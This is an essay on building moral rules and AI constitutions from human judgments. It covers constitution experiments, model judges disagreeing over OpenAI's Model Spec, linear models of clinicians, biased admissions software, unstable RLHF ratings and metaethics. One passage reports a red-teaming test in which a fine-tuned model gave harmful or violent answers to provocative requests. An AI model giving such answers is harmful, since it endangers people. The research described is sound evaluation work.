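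### Asking people for their reasons

A language model can easily guess wrong about why someone preferred an answer. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". In both answers, the assistant admits that it doesn't understand. The second answer is longer and mentions the two strange words, so a model might infer that people like detail. But the person who chose the second answer explained that the first seemed snarky and dismissive because the assistant asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

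Their method therefore starts from written explanations. A language model turns each explanation into general principles, a program groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. The researchers then score the summaries by how well they predict the original choices. A person's explanation is better evidence than a model's guess, but people may come up with a reason after they have chosen. Bell and colleagues say their method still can't establish which principles people used.

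They also noticed that choices in ordinary conversations produce few principles about danger. If a chatbot already refuses to help with violence, people seldom have to choose between a safe answer and a harmful one. By a rough keyword count, safety came up in 2.5% of the explanations and fairness in 0.7%. In PRISM, where people had described in general terms how AI should behave, the figures were 10.7% and 11.5%. The researchers therefore took five principles from the explanations and five from the PRISM descriptions.

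They compared the resulting constitution with one they made by applying the inverse method to the same choices, without the explanations. The inverse method produced ten principles, which were mostly about style, and several were nearly the same. For example, one called for a "detailed, well-explained answer" and another for "detailed informative content". The constitution made with the explanations also covered false or harmful information, bias and respect.

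Fifty-one people read both the new constitution and the inverse one. They preferred the new constitution by 41 to 10 for their own use, and by 40 to 10, with one tie, for governing AI across the United States. Forty-three people rated the new constitution higher for moral grounding, and two rated the inverse one higher. The new constitution also did better on coherence and on whether a diverse community could accept it, but about a third of the participants rated the two equally on those questions.

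When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference in agreement with the principles, in their perceived suitability for the general public, or in six of the seven qualities measured. However, their published intervals exclude zero for two qualities, fairness and resistance to distortion, and the inverse principles scored higher on both. With nine comparisons, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

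Bell and colleagues suggest that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This seems right, perhaps because people notice what a list leaves out. Few people would object to "directly answers the user's specific request", but ten principles like it, with nothing about harm, would make a poor constitution for AI. All 70 written comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution.

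Those comments also make it hard to attribute the result to the explanations. Half of the new constitution came from general statements of value rather than judgments about cases, and those statements may have supplied most of what people liked. A fairer test of explanations would compare the inverse constitution with one built only from explained choices.

The survey also measured approval, which is different from fit or prediction. People can approve of a constitution that predicts their choices badly, because they may value impartiality in principle and still choose the answer that flatters them. They might well be embarrassed to read a principle favouring long-winded answers, even if it matched most of their choices.

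The researchers then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' own classification, 37% of the answers from the model trained on the inverse constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% for the other model. The two models scored almost the same on a standard test of knowledge. The inverse constitution came from choices that rarely involved danger, so it gave the model little guidance on these requests. The friends' sentence has the same weakness when applied to a deathbed promise, though the consequences are worse here.

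### Three models read OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also publish much longer documents than these, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave. Like the first constitution, it was written directly rather than summarized from recorded choices, but any model that applies it has to interpret it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used it for their tests in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* because it was the only detailed document of its kind that was public at the time.

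The Spec combines broad principles, such as "assume best intentions", with specific restrictions and worked examples. In one example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections. Other passages leave much to the model's judgment. Under the heading "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", the Spec compares the model to a "conscientious employee", who may politely push back when a request goes against the user's own interests.

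Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value off against another. For example, a user might ask for a one-paragraph promise, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's computing costs. The researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude found a problem with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini with 36.5%.

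| Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Judges who flagged answers at random, at the average rate of about 40%, would agree 52% of the time. These three agreed 72% of the time on average, which is about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

The researchers read through the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. In one case, a model gave a parent a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 judged the response compliant with the Spec because the course contained no falsehoods. Claude judged that deliberately omitting two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a model refused to rewrite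 a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini defended the refusal by appealing to the standard of a conscientious employee, while Claude objected that the Spec lets users transform their own material. No judge was consistently stricter than the others across these examples.

The Spec's principles sometimes conflict. When a request might serve either research or harm, refusing it goes against "assume best intentions", but answering it may break a safety restriction. A majority of the judges found fault with all five OpenAI models' answers to 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and to 5.1% of the requests on which those models differed sharply. In that 5.1%, the majority faulted every answer even though the answers were very different, which suggests that some of these requests may have had no fully compliant answer.

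These figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. No panel of people judged the same answers, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have read the Spec more consistently. The AlpacaEval result was similar, and people there often disagreed about which answer was better, which is a reason not to assume they would have been more consistent here.

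*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes borrowing two remedies from American law: rules of interpretation that limit the judge's discretion, and a procedure for clarifying vague principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites Hart's warning that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they need interpreting too. Developers can at least find out where the uncertainty lies if, as Clifford and colleagues recommend, they give the same constitution to several executors before using it in training and have people look at the cases on which the executors disagree.

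## When a rule judges better than the people it was drawn from

Researchers who test a reward model or a constitution usually count it as wrong whenever it departs from people's choices. This makes sense only if the choices were sound. Sometimes the person who made a choice was angry or tired, or had something to gain, and a rule that departs from that choice is the better guide.

### Smith on self-deceit

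Adam Smith thought that correcting such verdicts was one of the main uses of moral rules. He thought we judge our own conduct both before and after we act, and are seldom fair either time. Before we act, passion lets us see only in glimpses how the matter would look to a bystander. Afterwards we are calm enough to judge fairly, but thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often look away from the facts that count against us. We may even try to revive an old resentment to keep feeling justified. Smith blamed this self-deceit for half the disorders of human life.

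Smith's remedy was the rules that people form by watching one another. He describes an enraged man who refrains from killing his enemy. If the man had never considered such a revenge before, Smith says, he would have thought it quite just and supposed that every impartial spectator approved. Thinking harder would not help him while he is enraged. The rule against such revenge does help, because he formed it when other people took revenge and he had no stake in the quarrel. It conflicts with what he thinks now but agrees with what he thought in his "cool hours" and with what he would think once remorse set in.

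The rule therefore still reflects his judgments, but better ones than he can make at the moment. The argument fails if his earlier judgments were no better. For example, a man who learned about revenge from a family of feuding cousins might have a rule that makes him dangerous even when he is calm.

Smith's evidence was ordinary observation. In the twentieth century, psychologists found tasks where they could measure whether a rule drawn from a person's judgments was more accurate than that person.

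### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists with varying amounts of experience. Each had studied 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

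For each psychologist, he chose weights for the 11 scores so that their weighted sum came as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights. The weighted sum is a *linear model* of the judge, and it can rate a new patient without anyone looking at the test results.

Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, and none was much less accurate. To check that this did not depend on testing models on the patients used to build them, Goldberg also built models from some of the patients and tested them on the rest. When he built them from half of the patients, 86% of the models still did better than their psychologists, and 72% did when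 he used only a tenth.

The improvement was small, and neither the psychologists nor the models were very accurate. But the result is surprising because clinicians believed that the meaning of each score depended on the others, which a weighted sum can't represent.

### Why a model can beat its judge

The *lens-model equation*, which Kenneth Hammond and colleagues developed and Ledyard Tucker restated in 1964, splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

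> Judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Each term is a correlation:

- Re shows how well the best possible weighted sum of the available facts predicts the outcome.
- Rs shows how well a weighted sum of the same facts predicts the judge's verdicts.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the facts roughly the weight they deserve.
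- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, in the outcome and in the verdicts. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

The linear model of the judge follows its own weights perfectly, so for the model Rs is 1. The second part of the equation then disappears, which leaves:

> Model's accuracy = G × Re

Suppose Re and Rs are both 0.7 and G is 0.9. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The first part of the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.44, and the second is 0.51 × C. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is about 0.44, well below the model's. The judge is more accurate than the model only if C exceeds about 0.37, so she has to notice a good deal that the model leaves out.

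Goldberg's psychologists were, on average, slightly less accurate than the rules drawn from their judgments. Their average values were 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. Applying their own weights inconsistently lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, while noticing things that a weighted sum missed raised it by about 0.05. They would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match the rules.

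A judge can depart from her usual weights because she is bored or distracted, or because she has spotted something unusual. The model removes both kinds of departure. This helped on average in Goldberg's study, but it could make judgments worse in the lending club, where a formula that used only harm and coercion would leave out the lie about the daughter.

Asking more people also reduces random error. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient, the averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the psychologists' random errors, so the model had little left to correct. But all the psychologists have to rate every patient to produce such an average, while a model, once built, needs no further ratings.

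### Choosing the weights at random

In 1971, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Professors had rated 111 psychology students after they were admitted. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, and a linear model of the committee correlated 0.25. The 0.19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so the comparison is weak on its own.

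It belongs to a larger set that Dawes (1979) used in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* to ask why such models succeed. One explanation is that a judge has good principles but applies them unevenly, and the model extracts the principles. If so, the judge's weights should do better than random ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 random models for each of five tasks. They put all the facts on a common scale and made each count in the sensible direction, so that higher grades always helped an applicant, but chose the size of each weight at random. They also tried weighting every fact equally.

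The table shows the average correlation with the outcome.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
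| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every task. In the last task, the experimenters had calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs, so the true rule was not a weighted sum. Equal weights still came very close to it.

Exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums usually rank cases in a similar order. Suppose one judge counts kindness twice as heavily as honesty, and another does the reverse. If the two qualities are unrelated and vary equally, the judges' overall scores for the same people will still have a correlation of 0.8. The judges will disagree most about someone who is very kind but very dishonest.

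These results weaken the idea that a model outperforms a judge because it applies her principles more consistently than she does. The judges mainly contributed the knowledge of which facts to consider and whether each should raise or lower the judgment. A rule can use that knowledge to judge better than they do while misrepresenting how much each fact mattered to them.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at finding and describing relevant facts but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, described what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' descriptions did. Balagopalan and colleagues, in their experiment with school meals and dogs, treated people's direct verdicts as correct and their reports of features as a poor substitute.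 In the Hodgkin's study, where survival time was the standard, the doctors' descriptions were more useful than their overall ratings.

Models of this kind need each fact to count in the same direction whatever the other facts are. This is reasonable for exam results, since a better mark rarely makes someone a worse applicant. But if Jonathan Dancy is right that a moral reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another, nobody can decide in advance which way each fact counts, and the success of these models supports moral rules less than it first appears to.

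### How general the result is

The best-known early exception came from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models built from their judgments 72%. A single ratio, of assets to liabilities, classified 80% correctly. Dawes recounts that Goldberg then reanalysed the data after adjusting the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models beat their officers, so the result depended partly on how the data were prepared.

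*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies in which people received no feedback on their accuracy. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The models were more accurate than the judges overall, and there was no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. The advantage was larger when the outcome was an objective fact than when it was a test score or another person's opinion.

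The individual results vary widely. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 comparisons from medicine, business, education and psychology. The model did better in 28, the judge did better in ten, and one was a tie. The median change was a gain of 0.04 in the correlation when the model replaced the judge, close to what Goldberg found. At the extremes, one model's correlation was 0.73 higher than that of students who predicted other students' attitudes from interviews, and another's was 0.19 lower than that of students who estimated IQ from inkblot tests. Several comparisons come from the same study, so these counts are only a rough guide.

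Kaufmann and Wittmann also found a larger advantage for models after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* had likewise concluded that uncorrected results understate how well the models do. The corrections depend on estimates of how unreliable the measurements were, so it is safer to rely on the uncorrected finding of a modest average advantage with many exceptions.

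Dawes thought the evidence created a moral obligation to use formulas. He overheard a young woman call it "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. He answered that an interviewer could not have told what she was like either, and that her grades represented years of work. He was also wary of exceptions, because a committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent turns away a higher-scoring one who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

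That is a good argument against casual exceptions. It assumes, however, that the formula is not itself treating some applicants unfairly.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a medical school in London, used a program to decide which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it in the 1970s after studying how the school's selectors graded applications, and adjusted it until its grades closely matched theirs. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that the correlation was 90 to 95%. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

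The program gave lower scores to women and to people whose names looked non-European. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in 1988. Franglen's program had reproduced a prejudice already present in the selectors' decisions.

This was an excellent rule by the test of fit, and probably by the test of prediction too. Goldberg's method could not have removed the prejudice, because a linear model removes only the unsystematic variation in a judge's verdicts. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weight it badly, a model of them will do so too. Averaging the verdicts of many judges doesn't remove a shared misconception either.

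A consistent rule may make a shared prejudice worse. Suppose a selector usually marks down applicants with foreign names, but sometimes forgets to or overlooks the name because an applicant's chemistry results impress her. Some applicants get interviews only because she is inconsistent. A model of her judgments marks down every foreign name by the same amount, so applicants no longer get interviews this way.

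Smith's enraged man could compare his present judgment with one he had made earlier, when he was calm. The selectors were presumably calm when they read the application forms, so a rule drawn from their calm judgments would have been no fairer.

Fitting the program to students' later success instead of the selectors' decisions might have reduced the problem, but the measure of success can contain the same prejudice. At Oregon, success meant professors' opinions of the students a few years later. Dawes had a sensible reason for choosing this measure, since such opinions largely decide which jobs graduates get. But it means that his models were better than the committee at predicting other people's opinions. If professors at some school undervalued women, a formula that accurately predicted their ratings would undervalue women as well.

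### Judgments that change

A linear model of a judge is useful when she has a fairly steady view and only sometimes fails to apply it, but people do not always have such a view. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

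Some of this instability doesn't prevent a rule from predicting a person's judgments well. Suppose a woman favours the younger patient in 85% of sessions, independently each time. A rule that always favours the younger patient will match her next answer 85% of the time, while her own previous answer will match it only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The occasional mismatch is therefore no reason to revise the rule.

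But an average can also hide the fact that someone has no view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common in the data used to train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and a chatbot greets them and offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The average is about 53, but she probably has no opinion about the greeting and gave a number because the task required one.

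Another person read a neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model, and rated it 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that she saw the answer as balanced when she gave it 87 and evasive when she gave it 54. She may have reasonable standards that conflict, and a rule set to the average would follow neither.

Researchers examined 44 cases in the PRISM collection in which someone gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, and four to problems such as careless reading. They classed only one as a real but unsettled attitude. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings and depend on how the researchers interpreted each case.

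Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a collection of people's ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The percentage comes from only three pairs of requests, so it could easily change with other wording.

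When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent participants, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the participants gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency.

Another possible explanation is that a test of consistency favours strict raters whether or not their judgment is better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then make the rule stricter without making it more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. The 18.6% does show that a developer can change many verdicts by choosing whose ratings to keep, even if every remaining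 rating is sincere.

### Judges who disagree

Pooling the psychologists' ratings worked well because they were all estimating the same thing. When people disagree about what matters, an average may be a compromise that none of them holds, though it can still be useful. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping an attacker against injuring him or endangering bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman gave each consideration equal weight. Everyone accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously.

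The disagreement about weights did little harm here because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect, an option that many moral disputes lack. All but eight of the bullets were worse overall than some rival, so any reasonable set of weights would have led to one of those eight.

Majority voting can also produce a set of answers that contradict one another. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a builder promised a customer that he would finish her roof by Friday, and she now wants compensation. Three judges agree on the rule that he must pay if he made a binding promise and broke it, and otherwise need not. They vote as follows:

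| | Was the promise binding? | Did he break it? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers violate it. The builder has to pay if the court votes on the two questions and then applies the rule, but not if it votes directly on whether he must pay.

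If a developer trained one model on the court's findings and another on its verdicts, the two could therefore give opposite results in cases like this one. Unlike the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found, this conflict can arise even when people classify the facts the same way for both purposes. More careful judges or more votes of the same kind would not remove it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting system can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual answers, treats all the judges equally, and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. A court has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it can let the votes on the first two questions settle the third, but then it orders the builder to pay even though two of the three judges think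 he should not.

If the questions have correct answers, the court can at least compare the risks of the two methods. Suppose each judge is right about each question 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the builder made a binding promise and broke it, voting on the separate questions makes him pay 61% of the time, and voting on the verdict only about 49% of the time. If he made the promise but kept it, voting on the separate questions wrongly makes him pay 17% of the time, and voting on the verdict 11%. The choice then depends on how often builders break their promises and which mistake is worse.

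These calculations depend on an assumption about how often the judges are right, and the only way to test it is to find out independently what happened. That may be possible when the question is whether the roof was finished on Friday, but when the question is whether a promise made under mild pressure is binding, the only evidence may be what other people judge.

### An outcome to check against

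Goldberg, Libby and Dawes could each say that a rule had improved on the people it was drawn from because they had something other than those people's judgments to compare it with. Goldberg had 861 diagnoses, so when a model disagreed with a psychologist, he could check which was right more often. Libby had a list of firms that went bankrupt. Dawes had professors' ratings at Oregon, which were separate from the committee's decisions, although they were also opinions.

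The friends have nothing like Goldberg's file of diagnoses to consult, because there is no agreed record of which broken promises were really wrong. If a linear model of their verdicts gives a different verdict on the deathbed promise, it may have corrected a lapse, or it may have missed what makes the case unusual. The friends can ask one another again when they are rested and have no stake in the answer, as Smith would advise. That will expose some of their mistakes, but not a mistake that all of them keep making.

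## What a moral rule answers to if not to judgments

Whether the friends could all be making the same moral mistake depends on what makes a moral judgment correct, a question philosophers study in *metaethics*. If an act were wrong for someone simply because she disapproved of it, she could never be mistaken, and no rule could improve on her judgments. Most philosophers reject this view, but they disagree about what to replace it with.

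Suppose a man promises his friend a quiet dinner for two on her birthday, but instead takes her to a party with twenty people she loves, and she is delighted. Keeping the promise would have harmed nobody and she had not threatened him, so under the friends' rule he was wrong to break it. But nearly everyone who thinks it over would call the surprise harmless. The friends can add an exception for welcome surprises, or they can conclude that the man did wrong and that almost everybody has failed to see it.

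### Moral facts that people can miss

Moral realists, in the usual sense of the term, hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, people's judgments are evidence about moral facts, much as the psychologists' ratings were evidence about their patients' illnesses. A rule that departs from the judgments may be more accurate than they are, but nobody has an independent record of moral facts, comparable to the patients' diagnoses, to check it against.

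A realist would usually add the exception for the party, because a verdict that almost everyone shares after reflection is strong evidence unless there is a reason to distrust it. Realists disagree about how often there is one. Michael Zhao (2024), in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, contrasts W. D. Ross with Michael Huemer. Ross thought our basic duties were self-evident and wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Huemer thinks our intuitions have a substantial chance of being false, since they may come from parochial biases or from the way someone describes a case, so he is much more willing to reject them in favor of a theory.

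### Judgments under better conditions

According to ideal-observer theories, an act is right if an ideally placed person would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every event vividly, judges without personal interest or passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would have made the definition circular. Kawall stresses that the act is right because the observer would approve of it, and that the observer does not detect a rightness the act already had.

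The friends' rule is then mistaken if an ideal observer would approve of the party. The guests' verdict is good evidence that she would, but they may have missed something, such as a dread of crowds that the birthday guest hid well. A rule can therefore correct people's actual judgments, but not the ones they would make under ideal conditions. Nobody can consult the ideal observer, so the friends would have to argue about how she would react.

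Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He called the theory subjective because it explains value through our attitudes, but he denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses the problem that people's responses may not converge. If half of us would still mind being misled about a birthday dinner, even under ideal conditions, friends planning the dinner can't use the definition to decide what to do until somebody decides whose dispositions count.

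Lewis did not expect this to yield a simple moral theory. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) quotes his view that consequentialism, which ties right and wrong to the value of outcomes, is "all wrong as everyday ethics". He also thought that an ethics of equal concern for everyone betrayed our particular affections. If people would still value their friends more than strangers under ideal conditions, a rule that ignored this would be wrong on his theory, however elegant it was.

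Michael Smith (1989), in a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, gave reason a larger role. In his account, an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that relieving someone's pain, when you can, is to that extent desirable. If there were a valid principle against misleading a friend even for her own pleasure, the people who found the party harmless would be reasoning badly, and their verdict would have to change. Smith accepted that there might be no valid principles of this kind, and that every judgment that an act is right would then strictly be false. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects his earlier book's explanation of how people can criticise one another's basic desires, and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

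### What follows from a person's own values

Constructivists such as Sharon Street think that a claim about what someone ought to do is true if it follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe her example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. According to Street, Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it follows from what she values. On this view, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and a rule can reveal the mistake.

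Suppose the host cares about keeping promises because he wants his friends to be able to rely on him, and the party did nothing to weaken their trust. An exception for welcome surprises then follows from his values, even if he has never thought of it. But another host might value keeping his word above everything, as Ann values counting. He would have reason to go through with the quiet dinner, whatever everyone else thought of the party.

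Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Other people could still condemn him by a rule that follows from their values, though it need not follow from his. Kantian constructivists avoid this result by basing moral obligations on our nature as rational agents, so the same obligations bind everyone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*). Southwood (2018) rejects Street's definition of constructivism and gives the central role to standards of correct reasoning. The friends also need some standard of what follows from what to say whether an exception "follows" from somebody's values.

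### Attitudes without further facts

Expressivists think that people who call an act wrong are expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not describing a moral fact. On this view, the friends' general disapproval of breaking promises conflicts with their approval of this surprise party, and there is no further fact they could have missed. They will normally keep whichever attitude they are more committed to, which here is probably the approval. An expressivist can still call the rule mistaken, but she would be expressing another attitude, perhaps her support for judgments people make calmly and with full information.

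Error theorists agree that there are no moral facts, but they think moral claims are meant to describe such facts, so they conclude that no moral claim is true. They could still keep or change the rule for practical reasons.

### Zhao's argument against simplicity without truth

Few of these philosophers would let the friends' sentence overrule everyone about one party. The harder question is whether a very simple theory, such as utilitarianism, may overrule a large share of our judgments. Zhao calls the search for such theories *radical moral theorizing*. It aims at principles that are consistent, simple (few in number, with few basic concepts) and deep (far enough from particular cases to explain them), even if they fit existing judgments less well. His argument has six steps:

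1. Anyone who gives up fit for simplicity and depth needs a justification.
2. The most natural justification is that simple, deep theories are more likely to be true.
3. This presupposes moral truths in a demanding sense, so that a theory can correspond to moral facts.
4. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths.
5. The other justifications open to anti-realists seem to fail.
6. Anti-realists may therefore have no justification for radical moral theorizing.

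Zhao uses "realism" more broadly than many philosophers do, to include views on which moral truths depend on human minds. Ideal-observer and dispositional theories therefore count as realist, and Street's constructivism apparently does too. Zhao's anti-realists are mainly expressivists and error theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes the topic as contentious and unsettled, so it is safer to go by what each view implies than by its label.

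### Counting the possible patterns

To support step 2, Zhao borrows an argument that Elliott Sober developed from Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably wrote them together, because students working separately would almost never produce the same words. A common cause makes the match much more probable than separate causes do.

Zhao applies this to moral duties. Suppose people judge that injuring others, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. If these are separate duties, each kind of act could have been wrong or permissible, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. In general, *n* separate duties allow 2ⁿ patterns. But if a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are *m* candidate features, only *m* patterns are possible.

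With ten kinds of act and four candidate features, there are 1,024 possible patterns if the duties are separate and four if a single feature explains them. If each view makes all its patterns equally likely, and one of the four matches the facts, then the actual pattern has a probability of 1/1,024 on the first view and 1/4 on the second. The facts therefore favour a single feature by 256 to 1. To still prefer separate duties, someone would need to have thought them more than 256 times as likely as a single feature beforehand.

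Zhao then allows for mistaken judgments and for a simple theory that doesn't fit every judgment. The table extends the example by assuming that mistakes are independent and that the other three features fit much worse. It shows the probability of people's ten judgments if the single-feature view is true, divided by their probability if the separate-duties view is true. A number above 1 favours the single-feature view.

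| Judgments the single-feature view contradicts | If 1 judgment in 10 is mistaken | If 1 judgment in 100 is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 232 |
| One | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Two | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Three | 0.12 | 0.0002 |

A person who started out undecided and expects one mistake in ten could just barely accept a theory that overrules two of her ten judgments. If she expects one mistake in a hundred, she could accept a theory that overrules one of the ten but not two. Zhao uses this to explain why Huemer is more open to radical theories than Ross was. He adds that realists who think moral facts are part of the natural world tend to expect simple explanations of morality, while those who think moral facts are separate from it have less reason to.

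The result depends heavily on treating all 1,024 patterns as equally likely. Someone who believes in separate duties might have thought from the start that each of the ten acts had a 90% chance of being wrong. The actual pattern would then have a probability of about 35% (0.9¹⁰), higher than the single-feature view's 25%. To use this reply, she needs a reason for those expectations other than the judgments she is trying to explain. If she has one, the argument from counting is much weaker against her.

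The argument also offers less support for views on which moral truth depends on human minds, though Zhao counts them as realist. He says everyday moral judgments come from a fast, unconscious and highly complex system that responds to many features. If an act is right because people with such minds would approve of it under better conditions, we should expect moral truth to be complicated too. Better conditions would remove some biases and so might simplify people's judgments, but a person's special concern for her friends is not obviously a bias.

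### Whether expressivists can use the same argument

Some expressivists, called *quasi-realists*, try to justify speaking of moral truth without believing in moral facts of the demanding kind. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are the best known. On their view, to say "it is true that breaking promises is wrong" is just to say that breaking promises is wrong. A quasi-realist could restate the counting argument without mentioning facts, by saying that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are more likely to all be wrong if a single feature makes acts wrong.

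Zhao doubts that this works. The restated argument requires people to be more or less confident of moral claims, and Michael Smith has objected that attitudes such as disapproval vary only in strength. Someone who disapproves more strongly of murder than of theft is judging murder to be worse, not expressing more certainty that it is wrong. Nicholas Makins has suggested that confidence in a moral claim could instead be how unambivalent a person's attitudes are. Zhao replies that it is unclear how this would cover confidence in one moral claim given another, which the argument also requires, or why degrees of ambivalence should obey the rules of probability. He admits that none of this is conclusive.

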